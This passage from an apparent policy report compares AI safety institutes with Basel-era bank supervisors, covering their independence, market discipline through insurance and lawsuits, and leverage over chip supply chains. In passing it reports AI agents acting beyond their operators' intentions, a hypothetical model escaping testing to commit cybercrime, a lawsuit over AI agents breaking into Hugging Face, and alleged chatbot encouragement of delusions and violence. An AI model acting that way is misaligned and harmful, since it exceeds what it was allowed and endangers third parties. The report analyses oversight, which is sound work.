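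The recommendations would also have to reach someone with the power to act on them. The FSB addressed several of its Swiss recommendations to the wider authorities because FINMA could not give itself new powers. If reviewers concluded that an AI institute needed a legal right to test models before release, the government would have to propose the law and parliament would have to pass it.

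## The independence and mandates of AI safety institutes and central banks

A government that accepts a reviewer's recommendation may lose office before acting on it. The same problem arises with financial standards. The Basel Committee's members gave themselves just over four years to introduce the last part of Basel III, so each agency was in effect promising to act under governments not yet elected. The other members had to judge how likely that agency was to keep its powers and priorities until then.

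Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a one-in-five chance each year that ministers will change an agency's mandate. The mandate then has about a 41% chance of staying unchanged long enough for the agency to carry out a four-year promise. If the yearly chance is one in twenty, that rises to about 81%. A regulator whose partner agency faced the higher risk would have good reason to wait before imposing costs on its own firms.

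Economists developed this argument about interest rates. A government that promises stable prices may still want cheap credit before an election, and people who expect this do not believe the promise. The promise is more believable if ministers cannot easily instruct the agency that sets the rates. The opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) traces the idea to the Revolutionary War, when Congress had printed so much money that the currency was nearly worthless. Congress then gave the job of keeping the currency sound to a bank whose directors answered only to private stockholders.

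### What makes an agency independent

Legal independence means that a statute creates the agency, defines its task and stops ministers from deciding individual cases. Budgetary independence means that the agency's funding does not depend on a yearly decision by people who may object to its work. The Federal Reserve, for example, funds itself from its own income, and many bank supervisors charge fees to the banks they supervise. Personnel independence means that the agency's leaders serve fixed terms and that ministers can remove them only for specified reasons. American lawyers use this feature to define an "independent" agency, as the law firm Paul Weiss (2026) explains.

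The Basel Core Principles, the Basel Committee's minimum standards for supervising banks, require supervisors to have both independence and legal powers. Under the second principle, legislation must establish the supervisor's operational independence, and neither government nor industry may interfere in ways that compromise it. The head must have a minimum term and can be removed early only for incapacity, misconduct or reasons set out in law, and the authorities must make the reason public. The supervisor's funding must not undermine its autonomy, and the law must protect its staff from lawsuits over actions taken in good faith. Other principles require that the supervisor have access to a bank's records and the power to make the bank correct problems.

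The Core Principles do not require the supervisor to be a central bank, and they allow ministers to choose its head. Countries do not always meet the principles. When the IMF and the World Bank assess bank supervision, they often find weaknesses in independence and resources.

A central bank's independence in practice can also differ from its independence in law. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored central bank laws on features such as the governor's term and the limits on lending to the government. They also counted how often governors left. Stronger legal protection was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries. In developing countries, the legal score had little relation to inflation, but rapid turnover of governors was associated with high inflation. If a central bank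 changes its governor more often than every four or five years, its governors probably don't stay in office longer than the politicians do.

### Four institutes compared

None of the four AI bodies below has the protections that the Core Principles require. The American body, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

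| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | EU AI Office | Singapore AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government decision, no statute | Commerce Department decision, no statute | Commission decision of January 2024, with tasks under the AI Act | Government designation of an existing research centre |
| Host | Science ministry | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department | European Commission's digital department | Nanyang Technological University |
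| Appointing and dismissing the head | The government, with no legally protected term | The administration, with no legally protected term | The Commission, under EU staff rules | Led by a professor at the university, with no legally protected term |
| Budget | About $80 million a year, from the ministry's budget | $10 million a year, which Congress must renew | €46.5 million to set up, within the Commission's budget | $37 million in 2022 to set up the host centre |
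| Power to compel access to models | No | No | Yes, through the Commission | No |
| Publication | Publishes regularly, with no statutory right to do so | Had stopped by August 2026 | Possible, within the AI Act's confidentiality rules | Publishes test reports, with no statutory right to do so |

The European and Singaporean figures come from Araujo and colleagues, who could not determine Singapore's current funding. The British figure follows from an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one.

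The EU AI Office has the strongest powers, but the Commission formally holds them and can change the Office's priorities. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which gives the Office some protection from those governments but none from the Commission's own politics. The Commission twice postponed the Basel trading-book rules to protect European banks, and it could respond to similar pressure from AI companies.

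Singapore's institute is the least like a regulator. Its university host may give researchers some academic freedom, but the institute has no authority over developers.

British ministers could abolish the institute or rewrite its mandate without a vote in Parliament. The institute also relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that changing this would take legislation. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days.

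Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously in June for a bill that would write the American centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

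### New names and new work

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the British institute, replacing "Safety" with "Security". He said it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Most of this was already the institute's main work, so the new name changed its public image more than its tests.

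The institute has continued its testing. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) cited results the institute had published in May, which measured how long a cyber task the leading models can handle reliably. Since late 2024, that length had doubled every five months. The minister also listed the institute among the organisations that had reported AI agents acting beyond their operators' intentions.

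In 2026 the institute moved closer to the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that Leung would also advise the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce on security. In late November the institute's two directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, and Downing Street published the letter. The institute still describes itself as a research organisation within the science ministry, and none of this gave it new powers over companies.

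In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the American institute's name, renaming it CAISI, and presented the change as a move away from regulation. According to NIST, he told it to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards. The institute's stated purpose changed more than its technical work. It continued to test models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, added evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, and remained active in the Network, which dropped "safety" from its own name that December. NIST now described this international work as a way to reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

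In April 2026, the administration hired a director for the institute and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has since also served as acting director, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Counting Elizabeth Kelly, who left in early 2025, the institute has lost at least three directors in under three years. This turnover is extremely high by the standard that economists apply to central bank governors.

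In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could change or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. The Associated Press reported no case of this, but it would be hard for outsiders to tell while the centre publishes no reports.

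Authority over AI has moved within the White House too. In October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio and a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The loss of published results matters more to the Network's other members than either new name. They could work with CAISI after June 2025 much as they had worked with its predecessor. But they cannot compare methods with a partner that neither publishes its methods nor shares the details privately, and they do not know who will lead CAISI in a year.

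### The Federal Reserve in court

Central bank independence is in dispute in the United States. In August 2025 President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history. Cook denies the allegations, and prosecutors have not charged her. She says the president wants to force the central bank to cut interest rates.

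On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided Cook's case together with that of Rebecca Slaughter, whom Trump had fired from the Federal Trade Commission without giving a cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Court overturned a 1935 precedent and held that presidents may remove the heads of such agencies at will. In *Trump v. Cook* it voted 5–4 to keep Cook in office while her lawsuit continues. The majority upheld the law that lets a president remove a governor only "for cause", and ruled that the governor must first get notice and a chance to respond. It did not decide whether the allegations against Cook amount to cause. A footnote left Trump free to try again with proper notice, as Sherman (2026) reported in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*.

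The White House then set up a committee of three Trump appointees to consider the allegations. On 6 November Cook and the Justice Department jointly asked the judge to put the lawsuit on hold (Raw Story, *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook*, 2026). Eleven days later her lawyer said in a letter that she would not attend the hearing, which he called a façade for a decision already made (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). The administration has scheduled the hearing for 14 December. Cook was still a governor in early December 2026.

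Pressure can also work without a dismissal. While the Court was considering Cook's case, the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chairman. It closed the investigation in late April, which cleared the way for the Senate to confirm Kevin Warsh as his successor. Powell stayed on the board as a governor.

The Court based the Federal Reserve's protection on the history of monetary policy, so the protection is less secure for its work as a bank supervisor. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the Court did not decide how much executive power the Federal Reserve may use while its governors have this protection. A February 2025 executive order had already put the Federal Reserve's rules for banks, but not its interest-rate decisions, under White House review. That month, Michael Barr stepped down as vice chair for supervision to avoid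 a dispute over whether the president could remove him from the post, but he remained a governor. A 14-year term protects a governor's vote, but the official in charge of bank supervision can still change soon after an election, as happened before the agencies softened their final Basel III proposal.

*Slaughter* also limits what Congress could do for the American AI centre. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the president's power to remove senior executive officers at will. It suggests that the Court may look for precedents from the country's founding before allowing others, and an AI regulator would struggle to find one. The decision did not directly address lower-ranking officials, so a director who answered to the head of NIST might still get some protection,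 but Jones Day expects legal challenges to that as well. Congress could more safely fund the centre for several years at a time and require it to publish its results.

### The case for staying close to ministers

Many bank supervisors that follow Basel standards are not central banks, and some have little formal independence. Japan's Financial Services Agency is part of the Cabinet Office and reports to a minister. China's bank supervisor answers directly to the State Council, the country's cabinet. Yet both are ahead of the United States, which has an independent central bank, in introducing the final part of Basel III. Independence therefore does not explain who moved faster. A government that wants a standard can order a dependent agency to apply it quickly, but the agency's commitment is reliable only while the government still wants the standard.

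Closeness to ministers can also bring money and influence. The Associated Press reports this argument for the American centre's new link to the White House, though the centre's budget has not yet grown. The British institute is better evidence for the argument. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, created it, and it has survived a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister, though no statute protects it. It has a much larger budget than its American counterpart, continues to publish and can warn the Prime Minister directly. However, three years is a short record, and all three prime ministers wanted the institute.

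Political support also helped when the White House interrupted the institute's access to new models. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on 12 October that evaluations of the latest models were under way, following work with developers and the US government. Even an institute with a fixed budget and a director whom nobody could dismiss would have needed a minister to raise the matter with the US government.

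## Market penalties for weak standards

Even if ministers protect a lenient regulator for years, they cannot make lenders trust its banks. A large bank renews part of its borrowing every day, so doubts about its safety soon raise its costs. If a bank has 400 billion of funding and its lenders demand an extra 0.25 percentage points, it pays another 1 billion a year. The increase is gradual because it applies only as old borrowing comes due, and insured depositors have little reason to demand a higher rate. Still, if a bank can reassure lenders with a good capital ratio, it has a commercial reason to meet the Basel minimum even when its own regulator would tolerate less.

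Economists call this pressure market discipline. If investors, insurers or customers put similar pressure on AI developers, a safety standard could influence the developers even where no law required it.

### When lenders discipline a borrower

*Market Discipline* (Lane, 1993) sets out four conditions under which market forces can prevent unsustainable borrowing. Capital markets must be open, so that lenders can charge more or refuse to lend. Lenders must have ready information about what the borrower already owes. Lenders must also not expect anyone to bail the borrower out. Finally, the borrower must respond to market signals. A bank close to failure may instead gamble on riskier loans.

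Banks usually borrow in open markets, and Basel II tried to give lenders better information by requiring banks to publish more about their risks. But lenders have less reason to penalize a risky bank if they expect the government to bail it out. Governments rescued large banks in 2008, and in 2023 US authorities guaranteed even the uninsured deposits at Silicon Valley Bank.

The penalty can also come very late. Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses were in its published accounts months before the run, yet its uninsured depositors kept their money there until they all tried to withdraw it at once. The IMF describes a similar pattern in lending to governments, where markets sometimes finance unsustainable policies for too long and then pull back sharply.

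### Did markets spread the Basel standards?

It is harder to show that markets made countries adopt the Basel standards. Ho's 2002 study of 107 countries found that market forces partly explained which countries implemented the 1988 Accord, but democracy had a more consistent effect. Countries that had been through a banking crisis were less likely to implement the Accord, which contradicts the idea that governments adopt such standards because they learned from a crisis.

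South Korea and Taiwan had no part in writing the Accord, and nobody forced them to adopt it. According to *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?* (Chey 2007), their regulators acted mainly because they feared that foreign governments would shut out banks that did not comply. Enforcement by the domestic regulators was then crucial in making the banks follow the rules. *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?* (2004), a working paper on East Asia after the 1990s financial crisis, also found that market pressure to comply was often weak.

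Later research suggests a more selective effect. *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017) examined survey answers from 100 jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee. By 2015, 71 of them reported adopting at least one part of Basel II, but the average was fewer than four of its ten parts. For Basel III, it was just over one of eight. Jurisdictions whose banks were more international tended to adopt more, as one would expect if foreign lenders and business partners cared about the standard. Twelve jurisdictions had adopted only the capital requirements, without the disclosure rules meant to help investors judge a bank. Regulators reported their own progress, so the true figures may be lower.

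Some countries adopted the rules although their banks had little to gain abroad. Making Finance Work for Africa's *Basel standards and developing countries* describes ambitious plans by West African regulators, encouraged by the IMF and other regulators. Most local banks did little cross-border business and showed little enthusiasm. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020), which covers eleven countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, asks why regulators of small domestic banking systems adopt standards that may not suit them. The Oxford research programme's *Key findings* conclude that global banks, the IMF and the World Bank put less direct pressure on these countries than scholars had assumed, with some important exceptions.

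Market pressure therefore seems to be a secondary cause of Basel adoption. It matters most for banks that need foreign money or foreign customers, and even for those banks, much of the pressure had to come from regulators.

### Who is hurt when a model fails

A bank's lenders watch it because they lose money if it fails. But much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on people who have no contract with the developer, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack with the model's help. These people cannot penalize the developer by paying it less or taking their business elsewhere.

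Bank failures hurt outsiders too, which is one reason governments regulate bank capital instead of leaving it to the market. But a bank's shareholders and uninsured lenders lose heavily when it fails, so their interests partly overlap with the public's. An AI developer's customers and investors, however, could profit greatly from a model that is dangerous to everyone else.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, bases his analysis of AI insurance on the difference between harm to customers and harm to third parties. If an AI coding agent brings down a client's computer systems, the victim is a customer who can demand a better product. If a model escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes, most of the victims are third parties. Economic models suggest that customers who can judge a product's safety will pay more for a safer one, so competition creates some of the pressure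 for safety that would otherwise have to come from the courts. Third parties rely much more on the law. Trout has an interest in the subject because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but his point about third parties counts against relying on markets alone.

The table applies Lane's conditions, loosely adapted, to the four groups most likely to put pressure on AI developers.

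| | Can they charge more or leave? | What do they know? | Do they expect a rescue? | Does the developer respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Yes, though few companies sell the most capable models | How reliable a model is in daily use, but little about internal testing | Rarely a consideration | Yes, on problems that affect customers |
| Investors | Yes | Mostly what the company discloses | Possibly, if governments consider the company essential | Yes, but much of the pressure is for growth |
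| People who sue | They can claim damages after the harm | Internal documents, if the case gets that far | Taxpayers may have to help if the company cannot pay | Yes, if the likely damages are large enough |
| Insurers | Yes, and some are withdrawing | Little, because there is little history of losses | Governments may have to cover the largest losses | Only if the price or the cover depends on safety |

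### Customers and government buyers

Customers have already made developers take back one kind of risk. Companies that bought AI tools worried that copyright owners would sue them over the tools' output, and in 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI promised to defend business customers against such claims. No regulator had to order this, because the customers stood to lose and could choose another supplier.

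Large customers also check whether a supplier could pay for its mistakes. By 2025, according to Trout, large companies practically required AI suppliers to carry general liability and cyber insurance. This gives insurers some influence over developers, but clients ask for proof of insurance mostly to protect themselves. They have much less reason to ask how a developer would stop a stranger from using the same model to design a weapon.

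A government could ask that question when it buys AI, since it is responsible for the public as well as its own offices. American federal purchasing rules have focused on other things. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and that December the White House budget office told them to write these principles into their purchasing policies by March 2026. A supplier that breaks such terms can lose the contract. The same method could work equally well for safety testing, but the order sets no safety threshold for suppliers.

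A powerful customer can also punish a developer for being too cautious. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, although a federal court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation. Anthropic lost business with one of the world's largest buyers over these limits, so a competitor considering whether to ask for similar ones would see that it could lose business too.

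### Investors and the stock market

Investors pay for some of a developer's mistakes. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and used its own resources to help pay. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI considered setting aside some of its roughly $60 billion in investor funds for future claims. Investors who expect more such costs should want either a lower share price or a more careful company.

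Growth may matter more to investors. Trout argues that many AI startups see the danger of falling behind competitors more easily than the danger of a rare catastrophe, and that a startup that grows too slowly can lose its investors' support. A developer that is careful about copyright because it depends on investors may therefore rush a model's safety tests for the same reason.

Researchers could use an event study to test whether share prices respond to safety news. They estimate how a company's shares would normally have moved with the market over a few days, and attribute the rest of the movement to the news. In February 2023, for example, Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8% in a day after Google's chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in an advertisement. The Nasdaq index fell by less than 2%, leaving about six percentage points of Alphabet's fall unexplained by the market. But the mistake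 was about a space telescope and endangered nobody, so investors were probably worried that Google was losing to Microsoft.

No published event study appears to isolate how an incident involving dangerous AI capabilities affected a developer's share price. One reason is that some of the most important developers have been privately owned, so outsiders have had no daily price to study. Large listed companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft have many other businesses, which makes the effect of one AI incident hard to detect.

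The fall in technology shares in November 2026 is poor evidence that markets penalise weak safety standards. On 5 November the Nasdaq lost 5.5%. Reuters, in "Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year", attributed the sell-off to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Opposition to data centres could eventually include safety concerns, but investors seem to have been thinking about how fast the industry could build.

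Thirteen days later, the Center for AI Safety published the statement, in which signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning others about it. The organisers timed the statement to come before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, and had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares to fall in response. Even if it lists at a disappointing price, the cause could as easily be the weak market as the statement. Some investors may also want Anthropic to race, since a company that wins could be worth far more.

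A stock market listing by Anthropic would at least give investors better legal protection. American securities law requires a company to describe its material risks in its prospectus, and investors can sue if the description is misleading. Anthropic would therefore have a reason to be careful about how it describes its safety measures. A successful claim would compensate investors who overpaid for shares, but anyone harmed by the company's models would need to sue separately.

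Investors could be less cautious if they think the government might rescue a developer. Trout notes that American administrations of both parties have increasingly treated frontier AI as critical to national security and the economy. He also considers the opposite outcome, in which an accident turns the public and regulators against the whole industry, as happened to American nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Investors who feared such a backlash would have good reason to care about safety, including at competing companies. But each developer would still be tempted to leave it to the others to protect the industry's reputation.

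### Developers in court

Liability addresses the main gap in market discipline because a court can make a developer pay for harm to a stranger. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, for example, required it to pay authors and publishers, rather than its customers, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Copyright owners have advantages in such cases, however, because they can prove that they own a particular work, and American law sets damages for each work without requiring proof of financial loss.

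*RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that 150 of 249 lawsuits over generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) concerned intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models. Yet 84% of the generative AI incidents in another database involved misinformation or deepfakes. The two databases count different things, and both are incomplete. Still, the pattern makes sense, because someone who appears in a faked video may never find out who made it, let alone prove that the model's developer was at fault.

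AI-related lawsuits rose by 137% from 2024 to 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

State governments have also begun to sue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI". They allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases assisted suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. In November, California sued OpenAI over a break-in by the company's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

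Attorneys general can act for large numbers of people who could not afford to sue or do not know that anyone has wronged them. In the October cases, many of those people were ChatGPT users. California's case is closer to the third-party problem, since the alleged harm was to another company's computer systems. All these suits are at an early stage, and it will probably take years to learn what kinds of carelessness the courts will punish.

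For the largest harms, damages would not be a strong enough deterrent even if the courts worked perfectly. Suppose a developer could pay at most $20 billion and had a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. The harm to the public would average $2 billion a year, but the developer would pay an average of only $200 million. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. Trout thinks the largest technology companies could survive a $20 billion claim, but he is less confident about smaller developers.

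Making developers pay without proof of fault would not automatically solve this. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability for companies could hurt the people it is meant to protect by greatly increasing the cost of insuring against injury.

### Insurers' exclusions and new AI cover

Insurers most resemble a bank's lenders. By some estimates they make 90% of all payments to people who win or settle injury claims, and the premiums they charge turn a possible future lawsuit into a bill that a company pays now. An insurer that charged developers with good safety practices a lower premium would in effect be enforcing a standard.

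Until recently, most ordinary business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they might cover a loss that AI had caused. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for injury, property damage and other harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already written a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals. S&P Global reported in February 2026 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to limit their liability.

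Nobody yet knows how many insurers apply these exclusions. Verisk's standard forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but RAND had no figures for the new forms, and Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write them, did not know how many insurers use them. RAND found that the largest group of insurers still neither excluded AI nor expressly covered it. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some insurers in Britain are adding explicit cover.

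Insurance exclusions are a crude form of market discipline. A general exclusion for generative AI applies to a business whether it uses the most carefully tested model or the least, so the business gets no better coverage by choosing a safer developer. Similarly, a lender that refused to deal with any bank would not reward banks for having higher capital ratios. Exclusions are still useful because a developer without insurance has to pay for its own mistakes, though only as long as it has enough money to do so.

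New AI insurance policies could distinguish between companies more precisely. Munich Re has insured companies against the declining performance of their AI models since 2018, and specialists such as Armilla and AIUC began selling wider cover in 2025. The startup Harbor raised $10 million in 2026 to combine insurance with supervision. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor wants to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. The monitoring would give an insurer something like the continuous information that a bank's lenders get from markets. But Harbor's clients are companies that use AI, so it could influence developers only through its clients' choice of model.

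Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. They found that insurers specialise in different risks, such as false answers from chatbots, copyright claims or deepfake fraud. They relied on insurers' public claims and warn that the actual contracts may cover less.

Insurers have particular trouble with losses that hit many clients at once. They can afford to pay for a house fire because few houses burn down at the same time. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI inspection system that passes a whole run of defective products and causes thousands of identical claims. A fault in a popular AI model could affect businesses in every industry, because they all depend on the same few developers. Leung and colleagues consider this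 the only really new problem for insurers, who have dealt with negligence, fraud and copyright before.

Available insurance cover is small compared with possible claims. Insurance Journal (2025) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay only a fifth of a settlement the size of Anthropic's. EconoFact explains that insurers lack reliable data on AI losses and often doubt that they could cover large ones.

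This may change as the market grows. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated. They compare AI insurance to cyber insurance, which also started small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, is more concerned that insurers are withdrawing now and wants the government to help build an AI insurance market. Both could be right about ordinary business losses, where insurers will gradually collect the claims data they need.

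Catastrophes are a harder case, and they are the main reason governments created AI safety institutes. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Insurers have little reason to study a risk they have excluded, so a developer that reduced it would get no discount on its premiums.

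Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. After Three Mile Island, American operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades their safety. Only its members can buy insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own together, and the institute's inspections affect what each one pays. Trout therefore favours requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a company they own jointly.

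But the nuclear operators already had liability insurance before the accident, and the insurance did not prevent it. They also had more to lose than an AI developer might. A reactor accident can destroy the operator's own plant, and damage to plants is much of what the jointly owned insurer covers, whereas a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital leaves the developer's computers intact. Federal regulators could also revoke an operator's licence if pressure from the other operators failed.

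## The leverage of the countries where the firms are based

Licensing also gives a government power over foreign companies. A Japanese bank that wants a branch in New York needs permission from American authorities, who can refuse if they think the bank is too weak. The United States and Britain had more of this power than any other country in January 1987, when they agreed on a common capital rule. The Basel Capital Accord followed eighteen months later.

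### The 1987 agreement

The Bank of England and the American banking agencies published their proposal on 8 January 1987, after three months of talks. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) describes a shared way of measuring capital and a single minimum ratio for all banks in both countries. Each loan or security would get one of five risk weights between 0% and 100%. Promises to lend would also count, although they did not appear on a bank's balance sheet.

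Scholars who emphasise power argue that other countries accepted a common standard for bank capital to avoid having their banks shut out of New York and London. In 1983, after the Latin American debt crisis, Congress told regulators to make sure that American banks had enough capital. The banks then feared losing business to foreign rivals, above all Japanese ones, that could lend more cheaply because they needed less capital. To protect American banks, the authorities wanted these rivals to meet the same standard. Foreign banks needed access to New York and London, so the American and British governments could make that access depend on meeting it.

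Evidence for the third step, conditional access, is mostly indirect. The Bank of England's notice contains no threat and only expresses the hope that Japan and the rest of the Group of Ten would follow. But a minimum for "all banks in both countries" would presumably have covered foreign banks' subsidiaries there. *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons 2001) reports that by some accounts Japan, Germany and France accepted the framework because they worried that their banks might not meet the standards of the two centres. *Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors 1998) goes further and argues that governments agreed only after the United States had used its financial market power to eliminate the status quo, so that Japan could no longer preserve it by refusing to sign.

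The others joined quickly, and by 10 December the proposal had the backing of 12 countries, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies will seek public comment on a proposed framework for risk-based capital* (1987). Japan won a concession in the final Accord, which let banks count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares towards part of their capital. This suited Japanese banks because they owned a lot of shares. In 1991 Congress made one condition of access explicit, generally requiring a foreign bank opening an American branch to show that its home authorities supervised its whole business.

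Simmons puts more weight on markets than on threats. She asks whether other countries have a reason to copy a new rule in the dominant financial centre, and whether that centre is harmed if they do not. For bank capital, she answers yes to both, because markets favour banks from strict countries and a bank failure abroad can spread to New York. Where other countries would gain by staying lax, she expects the dominant centre to use political pressure, often through an international body.

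Pressure probably mattered most in getting the large economies to agree, since Japanese banks had much to lose from a higher minimum capital requirement. Pressure explains less of the Accord's later spread. According to Quillin, more than 100 countries had implemented it by the late 1990s without any enforcement mechanism or systematic political campaign. Basel II and III spread less widely outside the Committee. Matschke, in a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, attributes this to the size of the financial sectors in countries outside it.

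In the late 1980s most of the world's ten largest banks by assets were Japanese, so the American and British authorities were not the home supervisors of the banks they most wanted to change. Their leverage came from controlling the markets where those banks did business. A country can therefore influence foreign firms that cannot easily do without it.

### Where the developers, chips and machines are

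AI production is much more concentrated than banking. The bank figures below come from the FSB's November 2025 list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide.

| | Concentration |
|---|---|
| Most important global banks | 29 banks in ten countries: eight in the United States, five in China, four in France |
| Training of frontier models | Almost entirely in the United States and China |
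| AI computing power installed since 2022 | 72% in the United States, about 10% in China |
| Design of AI chips | One American company, Nvidia, accounts for over 60% of computing power |
| Manufacture of leading AI chips | Almost all by one Taiwanese company, TSMC |
| Most advanced chip-making machines | One Dutch supplier, ASML |

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates the computing shares from customs records and domestic production. The figures for Nvidia and TSMC are from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which also counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. The training comparison comes from a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, who used an Epoch AI database of notable models. The chart is a rough guide because the database includes only selected models and companies do not always disclose how much computing power they used.

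Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The American government therefore has some influence over their data centres abroad as well as at home.

Two of the most important suppliers are outside the United States, but Washington also has influence over them. Its export rules cover some foreign-made chips and machines that depend on American technology. The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the other chip-making equipment, restricted exports of some of it in 2023 after American pressure. Attaching a safety condition to the supply of advanced chips would require only a handful of these governments to agree, fewer than agreed to the 1988 Accord.

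### Controls on chips and models

American law does not require companies to get a federal licence before training or releasing a frontier model. China comes closer to requiring one, since companies have to register chatbots and similar services with the authorities before offering them to the public. Both countries also have export controls, which can act as a form of licensing for technology that leaves the country.

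The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so Chinese developers cannot easily replace the chips they cannot buy. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had still brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

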